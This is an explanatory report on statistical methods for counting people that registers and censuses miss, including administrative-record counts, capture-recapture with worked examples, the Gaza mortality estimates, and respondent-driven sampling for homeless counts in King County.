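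A protected key normally requires a Social Security number or a taxpayer number that the government issues to people who cannot get one. Using keys alone would have excluded many noncitizens, so the researchers grouped the records without keys into clusters that each seemed to describe one person, and gave each cluster its own key. They placed children who were missing from the main files with their mother or, if that wasn't possible, their father, and added unlisted babies from Social Security's birth information. They removed people who, according to the files, had died or left the country. They also removed anyone with more than 12 addresses in two years, which usually indicates bad matching.

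For people with several addresses, they used a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 2018 records linked to the American Community Survey, and it estimated the probability $p_{ij}$ that person $i$ lived at address $j$ on census day. The researchers scaled each person's probabilities to add up to 1, so the estimated population of county $c$ was

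$$\hat{N}_c = \sum_i \sum_{j \in c} p_{ij}.$$

A student with a 0.7 probability of living at college and a 0.3 probability of living with her parents counts as 0.7 of a person in the college's county and 0.3 in her parents' county. This is sensible for dividing a budget, but an agency sending a letter has to choose one address. The random forest was also trained on people who had answered a survey, so it may be less reliable for those who never do.

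Noncitizens account for most of the difference from the census. Brown and colleagues counted about 32.5 million of them, at least 11.0 million more than the American Community Survey. Some of that gap comes from differences in classification, because the records also showed at least 1.7 million fewer naturalised citizens. The records' total for all foreign-born people was at least 7.4 million higher.

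Addresses may explain why the census missed many noncitizens. In the records, 19.8% of noncitizens had an address that the researchers could not link to the list of homes from which the 2020 census sought answers, compared with 5.7% of citizens. The Census Bureau generally does not try to collect answers from homes outside its list, so many of these people may never have had the chance to respond. The gap between the records and the census was widest along the Mexican border, especially in Texas counties with many *colonias*, settlements with irregular housing and addresses. PBS's *Simulation suggests 2020 census missed many noncitizens* notes that the census helps determine how the federal government distributes $1.5 trillion in funding.

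Brown and colleagues could link 82.3% of citizens in the administrative records to a person in the census, but only 40.9% of noncitizens and 15.4% of noncitizens whose legal status was unknown. Many of the rest may still have been in the census, which contained 54.3 million entries with too little information to be linked. They allowed for this by pairing those entries with unlinked people of the same sex, age group, Hispanic origin and county. That left 6.4 million noncitizens whom the census had apparently missed, including 3.6 million with unknown legal status.

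Records also found more very young children: 11.4 million under three, about 740,000 more than the census.

### How far to trust the extra ten million

The excess could come partly from counting people twice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have more than one key. The risk is probably greatest for people without Social Security numbers, because matching their records depends on names and other details. These are also the people who make the record count unusual.

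Another concern is that border records miss some exits, so a visa holder who went home in 2019 may still appear to live in the United States. Brown and colleagues counted 7.0 million people on temporary visas, more than twice the government's estimate of 3.2 million. They reply that only 1.1 million of the noncitizens apparently missing from the census were visa holders, compared with 3.6 million whose legal status was unknown, most of whom are probably long-settled residents. But that comparison assumes that people of the same age, sex, Hispanic origin and county are equally likely to be among the census entries without keys, whatever their immigration status.

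Unrecorded deaths seem to be a smaller problem. Administrative records have incomplete death information for people without Social Security numbers, but their count of people aged 65 and over was lower than any of the other estimates. If the records were still counting people who had died, that count should have been higher.

In a later experiment, reported in *Don't Leave Data on the Table*, Brown and Murray-Close (2024) used a stricter rule and included only people with verified protected keys. They started with a file from more than 20 sources, then added people who appeared only in the census.

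| Count for April 2020 | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| Records, including people without Social Security or taxpayer numbers | 341.6 |
| Verified people in records or the census | 336.0 |
| Demographic analysis, high estimate | 335.5 |
| 2020 census | 331.4 |
| Verified people in records only | 329.4 |

The two record-only totals differ by 12 million, so the choice of files and the rule for accepting a person can change the total by more than the gap between the August count and the census. The combined figure of 336.0 million is perhaps the best evidence that the census total was too low. It exceeds the census by 4.6 million without relying on the less certain keys, and it leaves out every census entry the researchers could not verify. It could still include people who had left the country.

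Administrative records also miss people. The researchers had driver's licence data from only five states, and data from a food programme for mothers and young children from only 14. Immigrants who crossed the border without inspection and never dealt with any agency may not appear at all. The census also contained 1.5 million people who seemed eligible but had no recent record. Hispanic adults aged 25 to 64 made up 20.3% of the people found only in the census, compared with 7.8% of those found in both sources. The records therefore seem to miss many people in this group, even though they find many others in it.

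Although the national total is larger, the record count also falls well below the census in some places. Brown and Murray-Close found in *Producing U.S. Population Statistics Using Multiple Administrative Sources* that it was over 15% lower in 5% of counties. Brown and colleagues got lower totals than the census in several rural western states, including Montana and Wyoming. This may be partly because some rural households collect their post from a box in town, so the files show where their post goes rather than where they live. In the 2024 experiment, 16.3% of addresses disagreed for people who appeared in both sources. A rural county could therefore lose money under a system that counted ten million more people nationwide.

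The keys are anonymous and the Bureau created the combined file for statistics, so no housing or food agency can use it to look up the people it found. Repeating the exercise would also require other agencies to cooperate, and Brown and colleagues reported in 2023 that several of the data-sharing agreements had lapsed.

### People who leave Sweden but stay on its register

Sweden has a central population register, and its main problem is over-coverage, meaning that it still lists people who have left. Anyone who plans to live in the country for at least a year must register with the tax agency, which issues a personal number. People need the number to open a bank account or find housing, so few legal residents are missing. They must also deregister when they leave, but many don't know this or have little reason to do it.

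Statistics offices in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Italy have used "sign of life" rules to remove people who have left but are still registered. Under these rules, a registered person counts as a resident only if at least one of several other registers shows activity that year. Some researchers instead exclude anyone with no personal income. Both rules can remove real residents, such as a woman who lives on her partner's earnings. Sign-of-life rules can also keep people who have left, because some records come from a household or an administrative process rather than from anything the person did.

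Brown, Matechou and colleagues (2026), in *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework*, allow for both errors. A hidden Markov model treats a person's true situation as unknown and infers it from a sequence of observations. Here the person is present, abroad or dead. With a yearly survival probability $s$, an emigration probability $e$ and a return probability $r$, the chances of moving between those states are

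$$\Gamma = \begin{bmatrix} s(1-e) & se & 1-s \\ sr & s(1-r) & 1-s \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows give this year's state and the columns give next year's. A second part of the model gives the probability of each pattern of register entries. It lets that probability vary with a person's characteristics and with unrecorded differences between people.

Suppose that each year 10% of residents emigrate, 5% of emigrants return, and nobody dies. Suppose also that a person abroad has a 20% chance each year of producing a record that makes them appear to be in the country. The table gives the probability that a person known to have been present last year is still in the country.

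| How often residents like this leave a record | After one year without a record | After two years without a record |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of years | 53% | 11% |
| 50% of years | 85% | 68% |

A sign-of-life rule would remove both people after the first year. That would probably be a mistake for someone who rarely deals with agencies, and even two years without a record would be weak evidence that they had left. An office that applied the 90% figure to everyone would tend to delete the residents who have the least contact with services.

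Brown, Matechou and colleagues apply their model to foreign-born adults who first entered Sweden between 2003 and 2016. The model tracks each person from that first entry, so it can correct the count of registered people still in the country but cannot add anyone who never registered.

### New Zealand's plan for a census from records

New Zealand has neither a population register nor a national identity number, but in June 2025 its government announced that linked records would become the main source for the census. Fieldwork had become expensive and less reliable. The public broadcaster RNZ (2025) put the cost of the latest census at $325 million. The national statistics agency's *Technical feasibility* (Stats NZ, 2024, updated December 2025) reports that 11% of the people in the final 2023 census data came from records rather than responses.

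Stats NZ starts with a list of everyone in any of three sources: births registered since 1920, visas granted since 1997 other than visitor and transit visas, and tax numbers. It links other files to this list by comparing personal details, then selects the people who appear to live in the country. The resulting count falls about 2% short of the official population estimate, and the shortfall is fairly even across the population. Stats NZ considers the count too inaccurate for uses such as health funding without a further statistical correction. A machine-learning model now chooses people's addresses better than the old fixed rules, but it is still less reliable for young people and recent migrants.

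The evidence on how well records cover Māori is mixed. An undercount that looks even in a summary does not show that Māori are covered as well as everyone else, and a record is only useful for Māori statistics if it identifies the person as Māori. Electoral rolls and birth registrations indicate whether someone has Māori descent for about 90% of the population. Most people without this information were born overseas, so the gap probably affects a smaller share of Māori than of the whole population. Existing records cannot supply adequate information on iwi (tribal) affiliation, which Stats NZ calls an essential requirement for the census. Rivers (2025), in *Statistics NZ admits data gaps in Pacific communities*, reports that records still misclassify Pacific and multi-ethnic people, who then risk being undercounted as groups even when the total includes them.

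The alternative to linking more records could be worse for the people those records miss. In its *Regulatory Impact Statement Modernising the census*, Stats NZ considered a cheaper survey census with little follow-up of non-respondents. It expected low response rates to disproportionately harm data on Māori, Pacific peoples and young adults. The case for linking records is therefore stronger when the alternative is a poorly funded field census than when it is a well-funded one.

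A New Zealand parliamentary committee examined the change in its report on the *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026), which would require census statistics every year from 2030. A majority supported the bill. Stats NZ plans an annual survey to fill gaps, special arrangements for Māori and other groups, and an outside panel to assess the records and methods but not to reconsider the decision itself.

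In its dissent, the Labour Party cited concerns that the new model could undercount Māori in a way that would be harder to see and challenge. It also noted that officials expected accuracy and coverage to fall in the early years. The Green Party wanted at least one more field census, in 2028, to check the records against what interviewers found.

The bill was still awaiting its second reading in August 2026, when interest.co.nz's *Government census changes on hold after Labour pulls support* (2026) reported that the reform had stalled.

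## The case for estimating the gap by capture-recapture

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate lists of the same population to estimate how many people are on none of them, which joining the lists cannot show. Its supporters argue that an agency with two or more independent lists can work out how incomplete its register is, and correct its totals, without first finding the missing people. The method began as a way to estimate wildlife populations, and the US Census Bureau first used it to check the 1950 census, according to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023).

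### Two lists

Suppose a housing agency has 600 of a town's residents on its register. An outreach team that has never seen the register canvasses the town and records 500 names, 400 of which are on the register. The register therefore contains 80% of the people the team met. If being on the register makes no difference to a person's chance of meeting the team, the register should also contain about 80% of the whole population, which would mean the town has about 750 residents.

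In symbols, $n_1$ is the number of people on the register, $n_2$ the number the team met, $m$ the number on both lists and $N$ the unknown population:

$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \quad \text{so} \quad \hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{600 \times 500}{400} = 750.$$

| | Met the team | Did not meet the team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Not on the register | 100 | 50 | 150 |
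| Total | 500 | 250 | 750 |

Together, the lists contain 700 different people, which leaves 50 on neither list. Multiplying the sizes of the two groups that appear on only one list, then dividing by the number of people on both, gives the same answer: 200 × 100 / 400 = 50.

The standard error is approximately $\sqrt{N(1-p_1)(1-p_2)/(p_1 p_2)}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the population on each list. Here it is about 10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 731 to 769. That interval allows for chance but not for a false assumption, and the method has five assumptions, which Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, sets out:

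- *Closed population.* Nobody joins or leaves the population between the two counts.
- *Independent lists.* Being on the register does not change a person's chance of meeting the team.
- *Equal chances on at least one list.* Either everyone is equally likely to be on the register, or everyone is equally likely to meet the team.
- *No wrong entries.* Every entry describes a real member of the population, and nobody appears twice on the same list.
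- *Perfect linkage.* The agency knows exactly which people are on both lists.

The third condition is less strict than it may look, because a register can be badly skewed without spoiling the estimate if the team is equally likely to meet everyone. Suppose 450 of the 750 residents are settled and 300 move often, and the register includes 90% of the settled residents (405 people) but only 65% of the others (195). If the team meets two thirds of each group, it meets 500 people, of whom 400 are on the register (270 settled and 130 who move often), and the estimate is still 750.

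Wrong entries inflate the estimate. If 30 of the 600 people on the register had died before the canvass, the correct figure would be 570 × 500 / 400, or about 713. Missed links inflate it too. If the agency recognised only 380 of the 400 people on both lists because of misspelt names, it would estimate a population of 789.

Račinskij corrects for linkage errors by rechecking a random sample of records by hand. If clerks recheck 120 of the 600 registered people and find four missed links and no false ones, the whole register probably has about 20 missed links, and adding them restores the overlap to 400. He tested this on a simulated population of 1,000 with lists covering 90% and 80% of it. When the matching missed 5% of the true links and made a smaller number of false ones, the uncorrected estimate was 4.5% too high on average. Rechecking a fifth of the first list removed nearly all of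 that bias, though it raised the standard error from 1.1% to 1.8% of the population.

### Estimating group by group

People who are hard to register are often hard for the outreach team to find too. Sekar and Deming (1949), in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, dealt with this by dividing the population into small groups of similar people, making a separate estimate for each group and adding the results. Hazra (2015), in *Estimating Hidden Events*, describes how they applied it to Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. They compared the local registrars' lists of births and deaths in 1945 and 1946 with a list from a house-to-house canvass in February 1947. The estimated total was larger than the number of events on the two lists together.

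In the invented example below, a town has 500 owners and 250 renters. Each list includes 90% of the owners and 60% of the renters, and within each group the lists are independent.

| | True number | On the first list | On the second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 500 | 450 | 450 | 405 | 500 |
| Renters | 250 | 150 | 150 | 90 | 250 |
| Everyone, as one group | 750 | 600 | 600 | 495 | 727 |

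An estimate that treats the town as one group accounts for only about half of the 45 people who are on neither list. Most of those 45 are renters. Estimating renters separately from everyone else corrects the total, but only because someone recorded who rents. It would not help with a difference that neither list records, such as a fear of officials.

Other researchers have used the two-list method where one official source was obviously incomplete. Hazra cites a comparison of two death lists in Thailand, which indicated that registrars missed 8% to 9% of deaths in 2005–06. He also cites a study of murders in South Carolina in 1877 and 1878, which estimated that the state archives lacked at least 58% of them and the main newspaper at least 30%.

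### The census follow-up survey

The US Census Bureau's Post-Enumeration Survey, the source of most of the undercount figures for 2020, is a two-list estimate, with the census as one list and the survey as the other. According to the National Academies, the Bureau tries to keep the lists independent by running the two operations separately and having the survey's staff draw up their own list of addresses in a sample of blocks instead of using the census address file. A home missing from the census file can therefore still be in the survey.

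For $n_1$, the Bureau uses an estimate of the number of correct census entries, because the raw count includes duplicates, babies born after census day and statistical stand-ins for people it never identified. It makes this estimate by checking a sample of entries, then divides it by the share of surveyed people it found in the census. For every 1,000 Hispanic people in the 2020 count, 942 entries were correct, and the Bureau estimated from the survey that the census had included 89.5% of Hispanic residents. The estimated true number is 942 / 0.895, or about 1,053, which gives the 5% net undercount that the Bureau published. For non-Hispanic White people, the same calculation gives 949 / 0.965, or about 983, which means the census overcounted them.

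The Bureau does these calculations within population groups, as Sekar and Deming recommended. It used to group people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and whether they rented. More recently it has used logistic regression, which estimates each person's probability of being counted from several characteristics at once without splitting the sample into tiny groups.

The results for places are weaker than those for groups. In 2020 the Bureau took each state's error from a national model that included the state as one variable, rather than estimating it directly. The National Academies point out some odd results. Florida and Texas, which have large Hispanic populations, had significant undercounts, as expected, but California, with an equally large Hispanic share, had no significant error, and New York had an overcount. Standard errors were also 60% to 80% larger than in 2010, because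 the sample was smaller and fewer households responded during the pandemic.

The 2020 census repeated earlier undercounts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025) reports that the Bureau persistently undercounted the same racial and ethnic groups, young children and renters between 1990 and 2020, as well as men aged 18 to 49. The survey's findings do not change the official count, and people have long disagreed about whether they should.

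### Demographic analysis as a check

Demographic analysis can catch people, such as babies, whom households leave out of both the census and the survey. For people under 75, the 2020 calculation was

$$\text{population} = \text{births} - \text{deaths} + \text{net immigration},$$

with each term added up over the decades since 1945. For older people the Bureau used enrolment in Medicare, since birth registration before 1945 was incomplete.

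The middle version of demographic analysis gave a national net undercount of 0.35% in 2020, close to the survey's 0.24%. Besides the gap for young children, the two methods disagreed about young women, for whom demographic analysis showed an overcount and the survey an undercount. The National Academies attribute this disagreement to student housing, which the survey excludes and where the census made many errors. The comparison therefore revealed a fault that the survey alone could not have revealed.

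Demographic analysis is also uncertain. The Bureau's low and high versions for 2020 differ by 1.0 million births, 2.4 million immigrants and 1.5 million older people, and their results range from a small overcount to an undercount of 1.21%. For Hispanic children under five, the range is 14 percentage points, mainly because the low version counts a baby as Hispanic only if the mother is, and the high version if either parent is. The method also gives no omission rates. It has so far given no results for states or cities because the Bureau cannot track moves within the country accurately enough.

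### Adding a third list

An agency with two lists has to assume they are independent, but a third list lets it drop that assumption. Suppose the town's food bank has a list of 205 residents, divided as follows.

| | On the food bank's list | Not on the food bank's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the register and met the team | 100 | 300 |
| On the register only | 50 | 150 |
| Met the team only | 25 | 75 |
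| Neither | 30 | unknown |

The food bank knows a quarter of the people in each of the first three rows. If only 50 residents were on neither the register nor the team's list, it should know 12 or 13 of them. It knows 30, so the earlier estimate was probably too low.

Statisticians usually handle three lists with a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of the expected number of people in each cell as a sum of terms. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for people on the register, the team's list and the food bank's list respectively, and 0 for people who are not. The full model is

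$$\log m_{abc} = \lambda + \lambda_a^A + \lambda_b^B + \lambda_c^C + \lambda_{ab}^{AB} + \lambda_{ac}^{AC} + \lambda_{bc}^{BC} + \lambda_{abc}^{ABC}.$$

The one-letter terms reflect how many people are on each list. The two-letter terms allow people on one list to be more or less likely to be on another. The last term allows the link between two lists to depend on whether someone is on the third.

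The model has eight unknowns but only seven counts, because nobody can count the people on no list. The usual solution is to set the last term to zero. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) explains that this assumes the association between any two lists is the same for people on the third list as for people not on it. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) describes this assumption as less restrictive, and more realistic in practice, than assuming that two lists are independent.

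Write $n_{110}$ for the number of people on the register and the team's list but not the food bank's, and so on. The odds ratio measures the association between the register and the team's list, and the assumption makes it equal in both columns of the table:

$$\frac{n_{111}\, n_{001}}{n_{101}\, n_{011}} = \frac{n_{110}\, n_{000}}{n_{100}\, n_{010}}.$$

Solving for the empty cell gives

$$n_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\, n_{100}\, n_{010}\, n_{001}}{n_{110}\, n_{101}\, n_{011}} = \frac{100 \times 150 \times 75 \times 30}{300 \times 50 \times 25} = 90.$$

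The lists contain 730 different people, so the new estimate is 820. The odds ratio is 2.4 in both columns, so residents on the register were more likely to meet the team, which is why two lists gave too small a total. The new estimate is less precise. Its 95% interval is about 65 either side, up from about 19, because the formula multiplies and divides by several small counts.

Analysts can also leave out some of the two-letter terms, which gives eight models for three lists. They often choose among them with Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. However, the criterion measures fit only to the seven counted cells, and models with similar scores can give different estimates for the eighth.

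### Deaths in Gaza

Recent work on deaths in the Gaza war shows how the three-list method performs on real data. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) reanalyses lists that Jamaluddine and colleagues assembled for a 2025 article in *The Lancet*. The lists cover deaths from traumatic injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Hospitals run by the Gaza Ministry of Health identified 22,347 of the dead, an online survey by the ministry collected 7,581 names, and obituaries on social media gave 3,190. Removing duplicates left 29,271 people.

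| Where the death appears | People |
|---|---|
| Hospital list only | 19,048 |
| Ministry survey only | 5,104 |
| Social media only | 1,469 |
| Hospital list and ministry survey | 1,929 |
| Hospital list and social media | 1,173 |
| Ministry survey and social media | 351 |
| All three | 197 |

Any two of these lists can be used to estimate the number of deaths, but the three pairs give very different results. The hospital list and the survey give about 79,700 deaths, the hospital list and social media about 52,000, and the survey and social media about 44,100. The lists therefore cannot all be independent of one another. Families may have had less reason to fill in the survey if a hospital had already recorded the death, which would make the overlap between those two lists too small and the estimate from them too high.

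The formula for the empty cell allows for such links and gives about 35,400 unlisted deaths, or 64,700 deaths in all. Each of the 197 people on all three lists adds about 180 to the estimate of unlisted deaths, so a few errors in matching names would change it noticeably.

Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated 64,260 deaths (95% interval 55,298 to 78,525). They filled in missing ages, sexes and months of death with plausible values, fitted several log-linear models and averaged the results. Dulce Rubio and colleagues object to the averaging because each model makes a different assumption about how the lists depend on one another, and at most one of them can be right.

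They also treat the missing details differently. Statisticians use characteristics such as age and month of death, called covariates, to make separate estimates for groups of similar people. Only 982 of the 29,271 records (3%) lacked some of this information, but 979 of those came from social media alone. Dropping them would reduce the number of records found only on social media from 1,469 to 490, and the simple formula would then give about 40,100 deaths instead of 64,700, a drop of more than a third.

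The new method keeps the incomplete records. It assumes that, among people of the same sex who appear on the same lists, the chance that an age or month is missing does not depend on its true value. This would be false if, say, relatives were more likely to leave out an old person's age. The method then uses random forests to estimate how people of each sex, age group and month divide among the seven cells, and applies the empty-cell formula within each group.

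A final step corrects the total using the differences between the actual records and the predictions. The remaining error depends on the product of the separate models' errors, so two errors of 10% contribute roughly 1%. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. In simulations with a true population of 5,000 and up to 70% of records incomplete, the average error stayed near 100 people, whereas filling in the gaps beforehand led to errors of more than 800 in the worst case. The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions, but nobody can confirm that the Gaza data do.

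The result for Gaza was 59,441 deaths, with an interval from 50,708 to 68,173. This interval overlaps so much with the earlier one that the data give little reason to prefer either figure. Both are far above the official count of 37,877, which included unidentified bodies. The abstract puts the true toll at about 26% above official statistics, but 59,441 is 57% above 37,877.

Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so an outside check is valuable. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a household survey that used none of the lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households and asked what had happened to each of the 9,729 people who had lived in them on the day before the war. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with an interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The survey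 covers six more months than the lists, so the two estimates are better compared by how far the official count fell short of each.

| Source | Deaths up to | Official count | Estimate | Official count is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 64,260 | 41% |
| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 59,441 | 36% |
| Spagat and colleagues | 5 January 2025 | 49,090 | 75,200 | 35% |

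This is unusually good but not conclusive support for a capture-recapture estimate. The shortfall may have changed during those six months. The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they relied on people who had fled those areas. They could not interview households in which everyone had died, and they counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. These gaps probably make the survey's estimate too low. But leaving out the interview team that recorded the most deaths reduces that estimate to 64,100, which would put the official count 23% too low.

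The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2025) made a narrower check by surveying the families of its staff in Gaza. Most of the violent deaths they reported were on the ministry's list. Staff families are not typical of the population, but the finding fits an incomplete list better than an invented one. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* also reports that recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

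By 16 March 2026 the reported toll had passed 72,200, according to *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026). Scaling that number up by the earlier shortfall would assume that recording had remained equally incomplete.

### Auditing an allocator's register

An agency could use the same methods to check the register behind an automated allocation system. It would need to take these steps:

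1. Define the population and the date, for example everyone in the county who was eligible for housing help on 1 March.
2. Save a copy of the register as it stood on that date, and remove duplicates and people who had died or moved away.
3. Commission a survey whose staff make their own list of addresses, shelters and encampments in a random sample of areas. They should not see the register or rely on referrals from the agency.
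4. Match the people in the survey to the register, and recheck a sample of the matches by hand.
5. Estimate the population separately for each district and group, with a confidence interval for each.
6. Add a third list from a different kind of source, such as a food bank, and see whether the estimates change.
7. Compare the results with an outside total where one exists, such as births for young children.

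The share of surveyed people who are on the register estimates the register's coverage, and is both the most useful figure and the simplest. The survey need not be large. If the outreach team had met only 100 residents and found 80 of them on the register, the estimate would still have been 750, but the interval would have been plus or minus 68 instead of 19.

An allocator usually needs to know how many people require help, so the interviewers should ask about need as well. In the earlier example, district B had 160 people in need, of whom 80 were on the register. A survey of a fifth of the district would find about 32 people in need, 16 of them on the register. The estimate would be 80 × 32 / 16 = 160, which is correct and would give the district its proper share of places. But the interval would run from about 110 to 210, and even interviewing half the district would leave a margin of about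 25 either side. Coverage of the whole population is much easier to measure than coverage of the people who need a service.

No agency is publicly known to have audited an allocator's register this way. Coston and colleagues came close when they checked phone-location data, but their voter files already showed how many people had turned up to vote, so they did not need to estimate an unseen group. Dulce Rubio and colleagues cite capture-recapture studies of homelessness in the Netherlands and HIV in San Francisco, two fields in which agencies also keep registers and ration help.

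## The case for reaching people through respondent-driven sampling

Capture-recapture can estimate how many people a register misses, but it does not find any of them. Respondent-driven sampling is a survey method in which participants recruit one another. Its supporters argue that people unknown to every agency usually know each other, so an agency can reach them through their acquaintances. A man who sleeps in his car may have no case file, but he probably knows several others who do the same. *Effectiveness of respondent-driven sampling for recruiting drug users in New York City* (2006) gives the practical premise that members of a hidden group are better at finding and recruiting each other than outreach workers or researchers are.

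### How people recruit one another

Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, introduced the method for groups that have no list to sample from and whose members may be at risk if they identify themselves publicly. A typical survey works like this:

1. Researchers choose a few first recruits, called seeds, often through clinics or outreach workers.
2. They interview and pay each seed, then hand over a few coupons, usually three, each with its own serial number.
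3. The seed gives the coupons to acquaintances who belong to the same group. Anyone who brings a coupon to the interview site gets an interview, a payment and coupons of their own.
4. The recruiter collects a further payment for each coupon that comes back.
5. Recruitment continues in waves until the sample is large enough, or until its make-up stops changing from one wave to the next.

The serial numbers show who recruited whom, and the limit on coupons stops one sociable person from filling the sample with friends.

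Each participant also says how many people they could have recruited. For *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012), McCreesh, Frost and colleagues surveyed male household heads in Uganda. They asked each man how many other household heads in the study villages he knew, counting only those who also knew him and whom he had seen in the past week.

Seeds are not a random sample, and the first few waves resemble them. This matters less as the chains grow. Suppose people on a housing register give 20% of their coupons to unregistered people, and unregistered people give 30% of theirs to registered people. The table shows the unregistered share of each wave.

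| Seeds | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Wave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All registered | 20% | 30% | 35% | 38% | 39% |
| All unregistered | 70% | 55% | 48% | 44% | 42% |

Both surveys are heading for 40%, wherever they started.

### Weighting by the number of contacts

That 40% is still not the true share, because well-connected people are more likely to receive a coupon. Someone with 20 contacts has four times as many people who might pass one on as someone with 5.

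Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, treat recruitment as a random walk in which each participant picks one contact at random. As the walk continues, the chance that it is at person $i$, who has $d_i$ contacts, settles at $d_i / \sum_j d_j$. Multiplying that chance by $1/d_i$, the chance of moving on to a particular contact, gives $1/\sum_j d_j$ for every pair of acquaintances in both directions, so the movements balance and the chances stay the same.

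If a person with four times as many contacts is four times as likely to be in the sample, each of their answers should count a quarter as much. The estimated share of the population in group $A$ is therefore

$$\hat{P}_A = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} 1/d_i}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/d_i},$$

where $S$ is the whole sample and the upper sum includes only its members in group $A$.

Suppose a survey reaches 100 people. Sixty are on the housing register and have 20 contacts each, and 40 are unregistered and have 5 contacts each. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their number of contacts, so the registered respondents have a total weight of 60/20 = 3 and the unregistered ones 40/5 = 8. The weighted unregistered share is 8/11, or about 73%, compared with 40% in the raw sample.

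An older formula, which Salganik and Heckathorn published in 2004, also uses the pattern of recruitment. If acquaintance is mutual, there are as many ties from registered to unregistered people as in the other direction. With the coupon shares from the earlier table, the unregistered share is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.2}{20 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.3} = \frac{4}{5.5} = \frac{8}{11}.$$

The two formulas agree here because the invented data satisfy the method's assumptions. Participants must report their contacts accurately and recruit from among them at random. Acquaintance must be mutual, and everyone in the population must be linked, directly or through others. Recruitment chains must be long enough that the sample no longer depends on who the seeds were. The sample must also be small compared with the population, because the formulas are derived as if the same person could be recruited twice,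 which real surveys don't allow.

An error in the reported contacts can change the estimate a lot. If the unregistered respondents had 10 contacts each but remembered only 5, the correct share would be 4/7, or 57%.

### From a share to a total

Respondent-driven sampling estimates shares, and the size of the population drops out of the formula. Getting a total requires a number from outside the survey. The multiplier method, which public health agencies often use, divides a known count of people in some subgroup by the estimated share of the population who belong to it:

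$$\hat{N} = \frac{\text{number on the register}}{\text{estimated share who are registered}} = \frac{3{,}000}{3/11} = 11{,}000.$$

If the register holds 3,000 members of this population, another 8,000 are missing from it. The raw sample, in which 60% were registered, would have put the total at 5,000, with only 2,000 missing. The difference of 6,000 comes entirely from the answers about contacts.

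This is the same arithmetic as a two-list capture-recapture estimate, with the survey as the second list, and much the same conditions apply. Flynn and Gustafson (2025), in *Leveraging Relational Evidence*, stress that the survey must be representative of the population and independent of the register. The survey is easier in practice because participants can say whether they are registered, so nobody has to match names.

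An agency could easily break the independence condition by handing out the first coupons in its own waiting room. If the recruitment chains were then too short to reach beyond its clients, the sample would overstate the share of people who are registered, and the estimated total would be too low. Outdated entries on the register inflate the estimated total, as they do in two-list estimates.

Flynn and Gustafson extend the method to cases where several subgroups have known counts. They estimate the total from each count, then combine the estimates, giving more weight to the less variable ones. An agency could use a housing register and a food bank's list in this way, although an estimate that varies little can still be wrong.

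### Homeless counts in King County

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development requires local authorities to estimate how many people are homeless on a single night. Shelters can report their own numbers, but people in tents and vehicles are harder to count. Most areas send out volunteers to count them on a January night. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, last did this in 2020, with about 1,000 volunteers. The King County Regional Homelessness Authority's *2022 Point in Time Count* (2022) says that such counts are widely understood to miss people.

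The county has used respondent-driven sampling since 2022. Almquist, Kahveci and colleagues (2024) describe the first three surveys in *Innovating a community-driven enumeration and needs assessment of people experiencing homelessness*. They had first simulated the method on a model of Nashville, Tennessee's homeless population and concluded that a survey should reach at least 5% of the population and ideally 20%. The 2022 survey barely reached the 5% minimum.

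Outreach workers and service providers helped choose the seeds, and volunteers interviewed people at sites across the county. Each participant received three coupons for recruiting others. In 2022, participants got a $25 gift card for the interview but nothing for referrals, and the longest chain had 8 waves. From 2023, they got $20 for the interview and $5 for each successful referral, and the longest chains reached 19 and 20 waves. Better software and shorter interviews probably also helped lengthen the chains.

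To get a total, the researchers multiplied up from the number of people in shelters, $N_S$. If $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated unsheltered share of the homeless population, the unsheltered number is

$$\hat{N}_U = N_S\,\frac{\hat{\mu}}{1-\hat{\mu}}.$$

The published 2022 figures imply that 42.5% of homeless people were in shelters. Dividing the 5,683 people in shelters by 0.425 gives about 13,400 homeless people, of whom about 7,700 were unsheltered. The official figures in this table come from KCRHA (2026). The numbers of interviews and sites come from Almquist and colleagues and from the county's later announcements.

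| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview sites | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| Interviews | 671 | about 1,450 | over 2,000 |
| People in shelters | 5,683 | 7,058 | 6,536 |
| Estimated unsheltered people | 7,685 | 9,810 | 11,829 |
| Total | 13,368 | 16,868 | 18,365 |

The unsheltered estimate rose by 21% between 2024 and 2026, while the number of people in shelters fell. KCRHA lists the additional interview sites as one reason for the increase, so some of it may reflect better coverage. The formula is also sensitive to the unsheltered share. Raising that share by one percentage point in 2026 would have added about 530 people.

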